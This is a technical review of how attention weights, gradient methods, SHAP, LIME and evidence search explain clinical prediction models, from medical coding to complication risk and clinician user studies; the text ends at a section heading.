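Removing the most attended tokens lowered LAAT's precision most. On the older MIMIC-III data, PLM-ICD's precision also fell less than CAML's. Li and colleagues think pretraining helped PLM-ICD use the remaining text. Discharge summaries do contain repetition that would make this possible, since the annotators marked more than two passages for the average code. PLM-ICD's weights can therefore identify useful evidence without identifying all of it.

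The results are also hard to interpret without a comparison with random tokens, because 200 random tokens from such repetitive text might preserve some of the codes too.

### How choosing 200 tokens affects agreement

Li and colleagues then compared the 200 most attended tokens with the human annotations in 64 summaries. They also gave the language model Gemini 2 Flash each summary and code, and asked it to extract the supporting passages. The position-independent results were:

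| Source of the evidence | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAML | 3.5% | 43.0% | 6.5 |
| LAAT | 3.9% | 50.4% | 7.2 |
| PLM-ICD | 4.8% | 56.4% | 8.8 |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 26.7% | 61.9% | 37.3 |

Precision here is the share of selected tokens that a person had marked, and recall is the share of marked tokens that the method selected. PLM-ICD's recall was not far below Gemini's. Its F1 score was much lower mainly because its precision was lower, and that precision depends heavily on the choice to select 200 tokens.

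The annotators had marked only about 14 tokens for every 200 that PLM-ICD selected, so most of any 200-token list had to be wrong. The effect on F1 is easy to calculate:

F1 = 2 × matching tokens / (selected tokens + marked tokens)

In the position-independent comparison, PLM-ICD selected 120,777 tokens, while the annotators had marked 10,269. Even if PLM-ICD had selected every marked token, its F1 score would have been only 2 × 10,269 / 131,046, or about 16 out of 100. Its actual score of 8.8 is poor, but less so against a maximum of about 16 than against 100.

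Selecting fewer tokens raises the score without changing the weights. In a separate test on the 50 commonest codes, PLM-ICD's results were:

| Tokens selected | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1% | 43.8% | 12.2 |
| 100 | 4.5% | 51.7% | 8.3 |
| 150 | 3.5% | 56.9% | 6.6 |
| 200 | 2.9% | 59.9% | 5.6 |

Cheng and colleagues instead selected tokens whose weight exceeded a threshold, which they tuned on marked summaries. For CAML, the threshold averaged 0.05. The weights add up to 1, so at most 19 tokens can exceed 0.05. CAML's position-independent F1 score was 28.5 on MDACE, more than four times its score in Li and colleagues' test. The datasets differ, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap. The score also had a standard deviation of 15.4 across three training runs, because one run did much better than the others.

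A long list can therefore be fairly sufficient for the model and still look wrong to an expert, because it may contain the few words the model needs along with well over a hundred that it doesn't. Li and colleagues still had good reason to conclude that the models' selections did not match human explanations, since only 7% of PLM-ICD's selected tokens were correct even when it selected 50.

Gemini received the code and searched for supporting text, without any information about how PLM-ICD had reached its prediction. Its score, like that of the description method in the physician's test, measures how well a search can find convincing evidence, so the much higher score doesn't make Gemini's extracts a better explanation of PLM-ICD. A hospital could use those extracts to help coders check a code, but should not present them as the reasons for PLM-ICD's prediction.

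### Combining attention with gradients

Another cause of implausible explanations is that attention often falls on punctuation. In *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) trained a modified version of PLM-ICD ten times with different random starts. In the runs with the least plausible explanations, tokens without letters or digits made up a large share of the five most attended tokens. They suspect that the encoder stores information about the surrounding text in the vectors for these tokens. The training loss doesn't depend on where the encoder stores this information, so the location can vary between runs.

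They propose AttInGrad, which multiplies two scores for each token. One is the attention weight. The other, called input × gradient, multiplies the token's input vector by the gradient of the output with respect to that vector and takes the length of the result:

AttInGrad score of token *n* for code *k* = αₖₙ × ‖**x**ₙ ⊙ ∂*f*ₖ/∂**x**ₙ‖

Here **x**ₙ is the token's vector before the encoder processes it, *f*ₖ is the output for code *k*, and ⊙ multiplies the vectors number by number. (Gradient-weighted attention is different, because it uses the gradient with respect to the attention weight.) The two scores tend to make different mistakes, and a token needs a reasonably high value on both to rank highly. Suppose a comma, "diabetes" and "patient" have these scores:

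| Token | Attention weight | Input × gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| "diabetes" | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| "patient" | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.07 |

Attention ranks the comma first and input × gradient ranks "patient" first, but their product, AttInGrad, ranks "diabetes" first. AttInGrad still can't show whether a token raised or lowered the probability, because it uses the length of the input × gradient vector, which is never negative.

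Edin and colleagues compared the tokens each method selected with the evidence humans had marked in 61 MDACE summaries, using thresholds tuned on other summaries. The table gives the average F1 score for individual tokens, with the standard deviation over the ten runs. The third column shows how often no token passed the threshold, which would leave the coder without an explanation. The last column gives results for models whose attention Edin and colleagues had trained on marked evidence.

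| Method | F1, ordinary training | No explanation | F1, attention trained on evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 36.6 ± 5.3 | 21.1% | 42.2 ± 3.7 |
| Input × gradient | 31.6 ± 1.2 | 9.5% | 32.0 ± 1.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.9 ± 3.2 | 5.2% | 32.2 ± 1.7 |
| AttInGrad | 41.5 ± 3.2 | 3.0% | 43.0 ± 1.9 |

With ordinary training, AttInGrad agreed with the experts more closely than attention or gradients alone did. It also had better comprehensiveness than both. Its sufficiency was better than that of attention but slightly worse than that of the gradient methods, so a developer who wants a short list of items that can support the prediction on their own might still prefer gradients.

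Much of AttInGrad's improvement over attention came from giving less importance to punctuation. When Edin and colleagues set the scores of tokens without letters or digits to zero, attention's F1 score rose from 36.5 to 40.2, while AttInGrad's rose only from 41.5 to 42.4. The gap between them shrank from 5.0 to 2.2. Developers can apply this simple correction to text, but not to coded records, which have no punctuation.

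### Training the weights on marked evidence

Developers can also train the attention weights to match human evidence. Cheng and colleagues did this by adding a second term to the training loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × divergence between the attention weights and the marked evidence

Using 181 marked summaries raised the convolutional model's position-independent F1 score from 47.7 to 56.8. In tests, varying the amount of marked data hardly changed the accuracy of the predicted codes.

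The weights may score better even if the model isn't using better evidence. In Edin and colleagues' results, the training raised attention's F1 score by 5.6 points but raised the scores for input × gradient and integrated gradients by less than half a point. If the model had learned to rely more on the marked words, those scores should have improved as well. Edin and colleagues therefore suspect the training mostly corrects a weakness of attention as an explanation and leaves the model's underlying logic much the same.

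Combining AttInGrad with token masking achieved similar agreement without training on marked evidence. Token masking trains a copy of the model to make the same predictions from only about a tenth of the input. The combination had an F1 score of 41.9, close to the 42.2 for attention trained on marked evidence. The trained attention had a worse sufficiency score, about twice as high. Most of the gain in agreement came from AttInGrad, which reached an F1 score of 41.5 without masking.

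Li and colleagues tried to avoid the cost of human annotation by training PLM-ICD's attention on passages that Gemini had marked in more than 80,000 summaries. With 50 selected tokens, the position-independent F1 score rose only from 12.2 to 13.2, although the fixed number of tokens limited the possible gain. They also trained a different kind of model to label each piece of text with the code it supports. On 5,000 summaries, this model had an evidence F1 score of 27.0, compared with 12.0 for PLM-ICD, but its codes were less accurate.

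### What the disagreements look like

An explanation can score low and still contain evidence that a coder would find useful. In *The Anatomy of Evidence*, Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025) examined AttInGrad explanations for two of Edin and colleagues' trained models. For the model trained on marked evidence, the explanation included at least one correct token in about 80% of cases but matched the expert's evidence exactly in far fewer.

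Where no token matched by position, Beckh and colleagues read the words. In roughly half of these cases, the model had selected an equivalent term elsewhere in the summary, such as "obese" instead of "obesity". They also found mistakes in the human evidence. One annotation for a code that records past smoking contained only "in the distant past", which would not justify the code on its own.

Other disagreements were about what counts as evidence. The models sometimes selected a drug along with a disease, such as "acyclovir" with "shingles", or a related condition, such as "anxiety" for a depression code. These words may have influenced the prediction, but a drug with several uses doesn't establish a diagnosis. Hiding these words would make the explanation more plausible but could make it less faithful.

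Beckh and colleagues also point out a gap in the usual evaluation, which covers only codes the experts assigned. The evaluation includes codes the model missed but excludes codes it predicted wrongly, because no evidence exists for those. But a coder reviewing the model's suggestions will see explanations for the wrong codes, and a convincing one could lead the coder to accept a mistake.

### From existing diagnoses to future complications

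A discharge summary often names the diagnosis that the model has to code. If the summary includes "hypertension", a coder can read the highlighted passage and decide whether the code is right, so the highlight is useful even if it doesn't faithfully show what the model relied on. No passage in a patient's record states whether a stroke will follow, so a clinician has to rely much more on the model, and a faithful explanation matters more.

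For the same reason, experts can't create an equivalent of MDACE for future complications. They could mark a patient's known risk factors, such as diabetes and obesity, but they would not know which, if any, would lead to a stroke in that patient. Agreement with their list would show that the weights fit medical knowledge. Training the weights to match the list could give clinicians the explanation they expect while the prediction depends on something else.

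Neither attention weights nor marked passages can show that the absence of a diagnosis lowered an estimate. Mullenbach and colleagues describe predicting codes for future visits as a more difficult task and leave it for later work.

Some of the methods still carry over to complication models. Developers can retrain the model, combine its weights with gradients and run removal tests without any marked evidence. They could also adapt the most revealing comparison from the physician's test by replacing the code descriptions with a list of the patient's established risk factors for the complication, made without consulting the model. If clinicians find that list as convincing as the model's most heavily weighted codes, their approval of the codes is weak evidence of what the prediction depended on.

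## What to use with or instead of raw weights

Raw attention weights don't show which codes raised a risk and which lowered it, and they leave out any information that bypasses them. Several other methods can produce a separate explanation for each complication. They differ in how much of the model they cover, what they compare the patient's record with and how long they take. None has performed best in every comparison, so developers have to test them on their own model.

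### Building a model with signed contributions

One option is to design the model so that its output splits into one signed term per code, as Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) did for coded records in *RETAIN*. Each visit's vector is the sum of its codes' vectors, and the recurrent networks only compute weights, so the vectors don't mix information between visits.

There are two such networks, and both process the visits from last to first. One gives each visit *j* an ordinary attention weight α*ⱼ*. The other gives it a list of numbers **β***ⱼ* between −1 and 1, which multiply the visit's vector number by number. The decoder is linear, so the contribution of code *c* in visit *j* to the log-odds of complication *k* is

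contribution = α*ⱼ* × **w**ₖ · (**β***ⱼ* ⊙ **e**꜀)

where **e**꜀ is the code's vector and **w**ₖ holds the decoder's coefficients for the complication. The contributions and the decoder's constant add up exactly to the log-odds.

Suppose an earlier visit contains metformin and diabetes and a later one contains obesity, with the same code vectors as before: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). The earlier visit has α = 0.7 and **β** = (0.5, 0.8), and the later one has α = 0.3 and **β** = (0.2, 0.6). The decoder's coefficients are (−1, 3) for heart failure and (1, 1) for stroke:

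| Code | Visit weight | Contribution to heart failure | Contribution to stroke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metformin | 0.7 | −0.35 | +0.35 |
| Diabetes | 0.7 | +1.68 | +0.56 |
| Obesity | 0.3 | +0.24 | +0.12 |

With a constant of −2 for each complication, the estimated risks are 0.39 and 0.27. Metformin and diabetes have the same visit weight, but one raises the heart-failure estimate and the other lowers it. Choi and colleagues point out that the visit weight alone shows which visit was influential but not why.

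In this example both complications share α and **β**, as in the original RETAIN design, and only the decoder separates them. Pham and colleagues adapted RETAIN to give each complication its own attention, but their version ranked patients less well than MuViTaNet, so making contributions readable may reduce accuracy somewhat. When Choi and colleagues predicted heart failure, however, RETAIN performed about as well as an ordinary recurrent network.

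The formula treats the weights as fixed, although they also depend on the codes. Removing metformin from the record would also change α and **β**, so the log-odds of heart failure might not rise by exactly 0.35. A code that mainly shifts attention towards another visit could have a large effect on the estimate even though the formula gives it a small contribution.

### Gradient-weighted attention

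For a model that already has attention weights, a cheap improvement is to multiply each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to it:

score of code *i* for complication *k* = βₖᵢ × ∂(log-odds of *k*) / ∂βₖᵢ

With a linear decoder, the gradient is the code's value, so the scores equal the contributions calculated earlier, including the negative one for metformin. If the decoder is nonlinear, like MuViTaNet's, the gradient describes only the effect of a small change in the weight.

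Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, developed a version for transformers, which have several layers of attention and several sets of weights, called heads, in each layer. They trace the output for one class back through the network to get a relevance score for every attention weight. They then combine the scores in each layer and multiply the layers together:

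layer map = **I** + average over heads of (gradient ⊙ relevance)⁺

explanation = layer map 1 × layer map 2 × …

The identity matrix **I** accounts for connections that skip the attention, and the ⁺ sets negative values to zero. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) explains that the same researchers later proposed a simpler version that uses the attention weights instead of the relevance scores.

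An older method called rollout multiplies the attention maps together without using gradients, so it gives the same explanation for every class. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) also criticizes it for assuming that information flows linearly through the layers. Gradients make the explanation specific to one output, so they could provide separate explanations for heart failure and stroke in a model such as *EveryQuery*, whose attention weights are identical for both.

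Setting negative values to zero hides from clinicians which inputs lowered the estimate. In the example, metformin's score would become 0, and a clinician would not learn that it had lowered the estimate. In a model with one attention layer, a developer can keep the sign, but scores from AttInGrad, the related method from medical coding, have no sign.

Gradient-weighted attention also covers only the information that passes through the weights. In MuViTaNet, it would miss the influence of **h**\*, and its score for a visit would still apply to a vector that includes information from other visits.

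### Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT

Integrated gradients avoids these gaps by going all the way back to the input. It compares the record **x** with a reference record **x**⁰, such as an empty one, and adds up the gradients on a straight path between them:

score of input *i* = (*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ⁰) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(**x**⁰ + *t*(**x** − **x**⁰)) / ∂*x*ᵢ d*t*

Here *F* is the output for one complication. The scores are signed and add up to the difference between the outputs for the two records.

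Suppose a model adds 1 to the log-odds if a record contains diabetes, metformin or both, by computing min(1, diabetes + metformin). For a patient with both codes, the gradient for each is 0, because a small change in either has no effect. Removing one code also changes nothing. But along the path from an empty record to this one, both gradients are 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so integrated gradients gives each code 0.5, and the two scores add up to the 1 that the model added.

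A program approximates the integral in steps. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that 20 to 300 steps are enough to come within 5%, and that the choice of reference remains an open question. Yeo and colleagues tried two references for intensive care measurements. With a blank reference, the explanation gives credit for the fact that someone took a measurement, while with the median value it gives credit for how unusual the result was. They chose the median because it produced more faithful explanations.

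The points on the path are artificial, since no patient has half a diabetes code. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced the method, acknowledges that it doesn't describe interactions between inputs. More importantly for complications, Chefer and colleagues report that in image models, integrated gradients and similar methods tended to produce much the same explanation of an image whichever class they were explaining. Six nearly identical explanations could therefore come from the method as well as the model.

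DeepLIFT also compares the input with a reference, but it is much faster because it passes the differences back through the network layer by layer in a single sweep. However, two networks that compute the same function can get different DeepLIFT scores, so the explanation depends partly on how the developer wrote the model.

### SHAP and LIME

SHAP and LIME need no access to the model's gradients or attention, because they only change the input and observe the output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on the Shapley value from game theory. It averages the effect of adding an item over every order in which the items could be added:

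φᵢ = sum over sets *S* without *i* of [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*F*(*S* with *i*) − *F*(*S*)]

Here *n* is the number of items. Lundberg and Lee showed that these are the only additive scores with a particular set of desirable properties, including that they add up to the prediction.

The invented example shows how this differs from the other measures. Its decoder has the coefficients (−1, 3), and an empty record has log-odds of 0:

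| Code | Attention weight | Signed gradient-weighted attention | Change from adding the code last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metformin | 0.665 | −0.665 | −2.30 | −1.88 |
| Diabetes | 0.245 | +0.734 | +0.92 | +1.73 |
| Obesity | 0.090 | +0.090 | +0.08 | +0.31 |

The three signed measures give the same direction for every effect but differ on whether metformin or diabetes had the larger effect. All three are correct calculations about the same model, but gradient-weighted attention holds the other weights fixed, while the other two measures let the weights adjust when a code is missing.

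LIME creates many altered copies of the record, runs the model on them and fits a simple linear model to the predictions. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit, according to a rule the developer has to choose. With one particular rule, LIME's coefficients become Shapley values, and Kernel SHAP uses that rule to estimate them from a sample of altered records.

Both methods depend on the model's output for kinds of records that may be absent from its training data, such as metformin without diabetes. Sierra-Botero, Molina-Taborda and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Interpretability Techniques for Healthcare Machine Learning models*, warn that someone could exploit this to manipulate SHAP explanations, and that the scores can change with the choice of features. With gradient methods, noise in the gradients can make irrelevant inputs look important.

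The cost of explaining all six complications for one patient also varies greatly:

| Method | Runs of the model | Backward passes for gradients |
|---|---|---|
| RETAIN's contributions | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 1 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 | 300 |
| LIME, 200 altered records | 200 | 0 |
| Exact Shapley values, 20 codes | 1,048,576 | 0 |

With a multi-task model, LIME and SHAP can use the same model runs to explain all six risks, because each run produces all six. Gradient methods still need a separate backward pass for each complication.

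### The PyHealth benchmark

*A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (March 2026) is the broadest test of these methods on hospital records, and its code is available in PyHealth, an open-source toolkit. The paper uses MIMIC-IV data to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. For each prediction, the researchers trained a transformer, a recurrent model called StageNet, and StageAttn, which adds an attention layer to StageNet.

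They explained about 1,000 random samples with six methods and compared the results with randomly chosen features. The score for each method was comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency). There were nine combinations of model and task, but only six for gradient-weighted attention, since StageNet has no attention:

| Method | Beat random features | Beat integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
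| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | – |
| Kernel SHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

GIM adjusts the gradients to account for how a softmax compensates when one weight changes. It was designed for large language models and helped little here. DeepLIFT did worse than random features three times, each time on a model with attention.

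Gradient-weighted attention also ran about 15 times faster than integrated gradients. The benchmark paper reports that explaining all 137,778 patients in the mortality dataset would take about 300 hours with SHAP and 64 hours with LIME, and calls both infeasible. That is true for a study of a whole population, but the average per patient is only about 8 seconds for SHAP and less than 2 for LIME. For a clinician looking at one patient, their weaker faithfulness is the better reason to avoid them.

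The benchmark did not test raw attention weights as one of its six methods. Its favorable conclusions about attention therefore apply to attention combined with gradients and don't support a screen that lists only the weights. The benchmark cites Chefer and colleagues' relevance method, but its description of gradient-weighted attention maps fits their simpler version better.

Four wins in six comparisons is also a narrow lead, and all six come from one database and two types of model. The transformer for length of stay was 24% accurate, compared with 59% for StageNet, so explanations of it are of little practical interest. Every model predicted a single outcome, so the results don't show how well the methods separate several complications in one model.

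The benchmark suggests adding an attention layer to recurrent models to make them easier to explain, since this did not seem to harm accuracy. However, StageAttn's AUROC was slightly lower than StageNet's (0.944 against 0.958 for death and 0.845 against 0.860 for ketoacidosis). A developer would need repeated training runs to tell whether such a difference is real.

### Where raw attention beat integrated gradients

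Yeo and colleagues did test raw attention. When they replaced removed measurements with the patient's nearest other value, HyMaTE was the only model on which attention matched integrated gradients on average. HyMaTE combines attention with another type of sequence layer. The table gives its comprehensiveness for each task:

| Database and task | Raw attention | Integrated gradients | New method |
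|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, death | 0.096 | 0.085 | 0.143 |
| MIMIC-III, long stay | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.124 |
| MIMIC-III, readmission | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.055 |
| MIMIC-IV, death | 0.047 | 0.045 | 0.120 |
| MIMIC-IV, long stay | 0.026 | 0.018 | 0.044 |
| MIMIC-IV, readmission | 0.033 | 0.057 | 0.096 |

Attention was ahead in five of the six settings, though often by very little.

The new method is a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each of a model's internal vectors as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Yeo and colleagues' dictionary has 1,280 patterns, each involving a few variables during particular periods, such as rising creatinine with falling urine output. A second network, the selector, then picks the patterns that account for a patient's prediction.

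Explaining a prediction through patterns is closer to how clinicians describe patients than listing separate measurements. The method had the highest average score on four of five models, but on the fifth, STraTS, it scored 0.016, compared with 0.067 for integrated gradients. Its lead on the other four may come partly from its training, because the selector's loss rewards choosing patterns whose removal changes the output, which is similar to what the test measures.

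The design could suit a multi-task model. A developer might learn one dictionary from the shared patient representation and train a selector for each complication, so that all six explanations draw on the same set of patterns. Nobody has tested this, and Yeo and colleagues validated the method only on 48-hour stays in intensive care. The dictionary also changes somewhat with retraining. When Yeo and colleagues repeated the whole process, 77% of the matched patterns shared at least two of their three main variables.

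### Searching for a sufficient set of evidence

The methods so far score items one at a time, but some findings matter mainly in combination. Nnamdi, Marteau and colleagues (2026), in *Tree-of-Evidence*, search for a small set of evidence that reproduces the prediction. Their models use hourly summaries of vital signs and laboratory values, together with short passages from radiology reports. The search adds one hour or passage at a time, keeps the eight best sets at each step and scores each set by

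confidence in the original prediction + (1 − change in risk) − 0.05 × number of items

The formula doesn't always favour the set of hours that best matches the model's estimate from the full record. Suppose that estimate is a risk of 0.80. If two hours alone give 0.75, their score is 0.75 + 0.95 − 0.10 = 1.60. Adding a third hour that brings the risk to exactly 0.80 raises the score to 1.65. Two other hours that give 0.95 would score 1.70, although they exaggerate the full-record estimate.

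Nnamdi and colleagues compared the method with LIME and SHAP for predicting death in hospital. The gap is the average difference between the risk from the full record and the risk from the selected items:

| Items kept | LIME: AUROC | LIME: gap | SHAP: AUROC | SHAP: gap | Tree-of-Evidence: AUROC | Tree-of-Evidence: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.564 | 0.229 | 0.764 | 0.123 | 0.783 | 0.096 |
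| 5 | 0.695 | 0.171 | 0.801 | 0.039 | 0.800 | 0.040 |
| 10 | 0.743 | 0.126 | 0.802 | 0.024 | 0.803 | 0.035 |

The full model's AUROC was 0.806, so five items were nearly enough to match it. The search clearly helped when limited to one item, but with ten items SHAP matched the model's predicted risks more closely than the search did. The search adds only about 13 milliseconds per patient.

It may also help identify unreliable predictions. For 30% of false alarms in MIMIC-IV, the search reached its limit without finding enough evidence, compared with 7% of correct warnings.

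Tree-of-Evidence has so far worked only with models that process each type of data separately and add the results at the end. MuViTaNet combines its two views before the decoder, so a developer would have to adapt the search. The search also returns a set of items without indicating whether each one raised or lowered the prediction, so it is better suited to finding which items were enough for that prediction.

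### Why the rankings differ

In an early comparison of attention and SHAP, *Can Attention Be Used to Explain EHR-Based Mortality Prediction Tasks*, Feng, Hanna and colleagues (2023) predicted deaths after haemorrhagic stroke (bleeding in or around the brain) from 614 intensive care stays. They replaced the most important features with random values and measured how far the AUROC fell. They concluded that attention was more faithful than SHAP, but they had tested attention in their own model and SHAP in two other models. Such rankings can easily mislead, because a larger fall can mean only that one model is more sensitive to damaged inputs.

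In the study's attention model, replacing the features that SHAP ranked highest lowered the AUROC by 0.40, while replacing those that attention ranked highest lowered it by 0.36. Attention was slightly better at finding features that didn't matter, so the study doesn't clearly support either method.

The later studies mostly avoid this mistake, but they use the same names for different procedures. SHAP matched Tree-of-Evidence when it scored at most 24 hours and 20 passages. A version of SHAP for time series did poorly in Yeo and colleagues' test, where it scored individual measurements of more than 130 variables. SHAP estimates its scores from a limited number of altered records, so the estimates are much rougher when there are so many more items to score.

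The comprehensiveness score also depends on how a method handles negative values. Yeo and colleagues ranked integrated gradients by size, ignoring sign, so strong evidence against a prediction could appear near the top. Removing that evidence makes the model more confident and lowers the score. Chefer and colleagues' method drops negative values, which gives it an advantage on this measure but hides evidence against the prediction that a clinician might want to see.

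Finally, the studies use different metrics. The PyHealth benchmark multiplies two measures together, Yeo and colleagues average over several amounts of removal, and Nnamdi and colleagues measure how closely a few items reproduce the risk. Yeo and colleagues found that even changing how items are removed can reverse the ranking of attention and integrated gradients.

### A procedure for six complications

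For MuViTaNet as published, integrated gradients is the safest starting point, because it includes age, region and everything that reaches the decoder through **h**\*. If a developer keeps only the code view, signed gradient-weighted attention should be nearly as informative and much cheaper. The work could go as follows:

1. Choose one reference for all six complications, so that the explanations don't differ merely because their references do. An empty record gives credit to every sign of medical history. The average result over several real records, from women of the same age group who developed no complication, is more useful.
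2. Compute signed scores for the log-odds of each complication. Add up each code's scores over all visits, and list age and region separately.
3. Run the removal test described earlier on test patients, with random removals for comparison. Also remove the codes with the largest raw weights, to see whether the new scores do better.
4. Report the results for each complication separately, since a method can work for hypertension and fail for atrial fibrillation.

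The developer then has to check whether the six explanations differ for good reason. One check is to see how each removal affects the other complications. Here are some invented results for two of them:

| Codes removed | Change in log-odds of heart failure | Change in log-odds of stroke |
|---|---|---|
| Highest for heart failure | −0.90 | −0.60 |
| Highest for stroke | −0.85 | −0.62 |
| Random | −0.10 | −0.08 |

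The numbers should be compared down each column, because one output may be more sensitive to any change than the other. Removing the stroke codes lowers the stroke estimate by only 0.02 more than removing the heart-failure codes does. Both lists are faithful, but they mostly describe a general cardiac risk.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values also let the developer find how much of a feature's contribution is specific to one complication, by subtracting its average contribution over all complications. If diabetes adds 0.9 to the log-odds of heart failure and an average of 0.8 over all six complications, only 0.1 is specific to heart failure. If an abnormal heart rhythm adds 0.5 to the log-odds of atrial fibrillation and an average of 0.2 over all six, 0.3 is specific to atrial fibrillation. This doesn't work if negative scores have been set to zero.

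Differences between complications should also be larger than differences between training runs. If the stroke and heart failure lists overlap as much as two stroke lists from retrained copies of the model, there is no reason to interpret the codes that differ.

A final check uses a case where the developer knows the right answer. Nnamdi and colleagues retrained a model with a deliberately misleading feature to see how their search would respond. A developer could similarly add an artificial code to the training records, make it more common among women who had a stroke but unrelated to the other five complications, and retrain the model. The code should then have a high score for stroke and a score near zero for the rest. If it also scores highly for heart failure, the developer can remove it and run the model again to find out whether the model or the explanation method has mixed up the two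 complications. The problem is in the model if the heart-failure estimate changes substantially, and in the explanation method if the estimate barely moves.

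## What to show clinicians, and how to check that it helps

An explanation method can pass removal tests for all six complications and still be useless to clinicians. They may ignore a faithful list of reasons, or the list may make them trust a wrong prediction more. In most experiments so far, clinicians gained more from the prediction than from the explanation. Very few of these experiments used patient records, and even fewer used attention weights.

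### What a display is for

A display of reasons can help a clinician decide, expose a wrong prediction or win the clinician's trust. Each aim needs different evidence:

| Aim | Evidence that the display works | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Help the clinician decide | Better decisions with the risk and its reasons than with the risk alone | Better decisions than without any model |
| Expose a wrong prediction | Clinicians override more wrong predictions, but no more of the right ones | Higher average accuracy when most predictions are right |
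| Win trust | Clinicians trust the model more where it is more accurate | High ratings for trust or satisfaction |

*From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, lists seven questions to ask about an AI tool. The first is what decision the tool changes. For example, a high estimated risk of heart failure might lead a doctor to order a heart scan before chemotherapy. A better display won't help if nobody can name such an action.

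A display can raise clinicians' average accuracy and still be harmful, because they may miss more of the model's mistakes. Suppose clinicians assess 100 patients, and the model is right about 80 of them. When they see only the predicted risk, the clinicians follow 70 of the 80 right predictions and override 12 of the 20 wrong ones, so they make 82 correct judgements. With a more persuasive display, they might follow 78 of the right predictions but override only 7 of the wrong ones. They would make 85 correct judgements but miss five more of the model's mistakes.

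Fredriksdotter, Kuratomi Hernandez and Quintero (2026) found a similar pattern in *Comparing Explanatory and Exploratory Explainable User Interfaces for AI-Supported Clinical Decision-Making*. Healthcare professionals performed equally well on average with two interfaces, but with the more exploratory one, less experienced clinicians were less sceptical when scepticism was warranted, and confidence rose without a matching rise in accuracy. The average did not show this problem because most predictions were right.

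Explanations can raise clinicians' trust in a model's advice, but more acceptance is an improvement only when the advice is right. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025), doctors accepted a model's advice more readily when it came with a clinical explanation than when it came alone or with SHAP scores. The 63 participants were deciding which blood products to order before surgery, according to *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026). Clinicians' reported trust can also differ from their behaviour. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites earlier research which found that they may express scepticism about AI advice and still follow it.

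### Experts' ratings of attention weights

In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) asked five medical experts to sort research articles by study design, such as randomised trial or systematic review. Each expert labelled 200 articles. A language model suggested a category and gave its probability. Three versions of the screen marked words in the abstract according to their attention weights, using a darker background, darker text or a bar under each word, and a fourth showed plain text. The experts rated the helpfulness of the probability and the marked words from 1 to 5.

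The marked words got low ratings, with reported averages of 2.1 to 2.6 for the background, 2.0 to 2.3 for text brightness and 1.6 to 1.8 for bars, depending on the type of article. The probability averaged above 4 for every type. Bars should be the easiest format to read precisely, so their low ratings are a reason for caution about showing attention weights in a bar chart. The experts also found bars the most frustrating (49 on a scale of 100) and plain text the least (28).

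Five people are too few to represent clinicians in general, and sorting literature is very different from treating patients. The model was highly accurate, with an F1 score of 0.97, so its probability was almost certain to seem helpful, and the experts had few mistakes to catch. The words could have affected the experts' decisions despite a low rating.

Small panels can also give high ratings. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians gave SHAP explanations average scores of 3.6 to 4.6 out of 5. The paper cautions that these ratings are not evidence of clinical benefit.

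### Attention scores beside predicted risks

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to a MuViTaNet display. Its system, AICare, predicts death within a year for dialysis patients and premature birth for women carrying more than one baby. AICare uses attention to give each item in the record an importance score from 0 to 1. The screen shows these scores beside a graph of the patient's risk over time and a summary written by a language model.

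Sixteen clinicians, including nurses and trainees, each assessed ten real cases. They used AICare for five and an ordinary summary of the record for the other five. Not every result covers all 16:

| Measure | Clinicians | Without AICare | With AICare | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 16 | 3.29 | 3.71 | 0.018 |
| Mental workload (0 to 100) | 16 | 47.5 | 41.6 | 0.023 |
| Seconds per case | 12 | 113 | 118 | 0.774 |
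| Correct assessments | 8 | 62.5% | 72.5% | 0.619 |

The clinicians became more confident and found the work easier, but the gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The last row covers 40 assessments in each condition, and 25 were correct without AICare and 29 with it. Accuracy rose from 56% to 80% for the five senior clinicians and fell from 73% to 60% for the three junior ones. These groups are far too small to show a benefit or a harm, but a larger trial should check whether junior clinicians become more confident and less accurate.

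The study also can't separate the effect of the attention scores from that of the risk graph or the written summary, because the comparison screen had none of the three.

The interviews give a better idea of how clinicians use such scores. One doctor, who usually focused on albumin and potassium, saw high scores for sodium and parathyroid hormone and said that they "opened up my thinking". A chief physician distrusted the system because it gave priority to cystatin C, a blood marker that doctors would not conventionally prioritize. Both were judging whether the scores were plausible, but only a removal test could have shown whether sodium had affected the estimate, or whether the cystatin C score revealed a fault in the model or was just a misleading weight.

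### When the prediction is wrong

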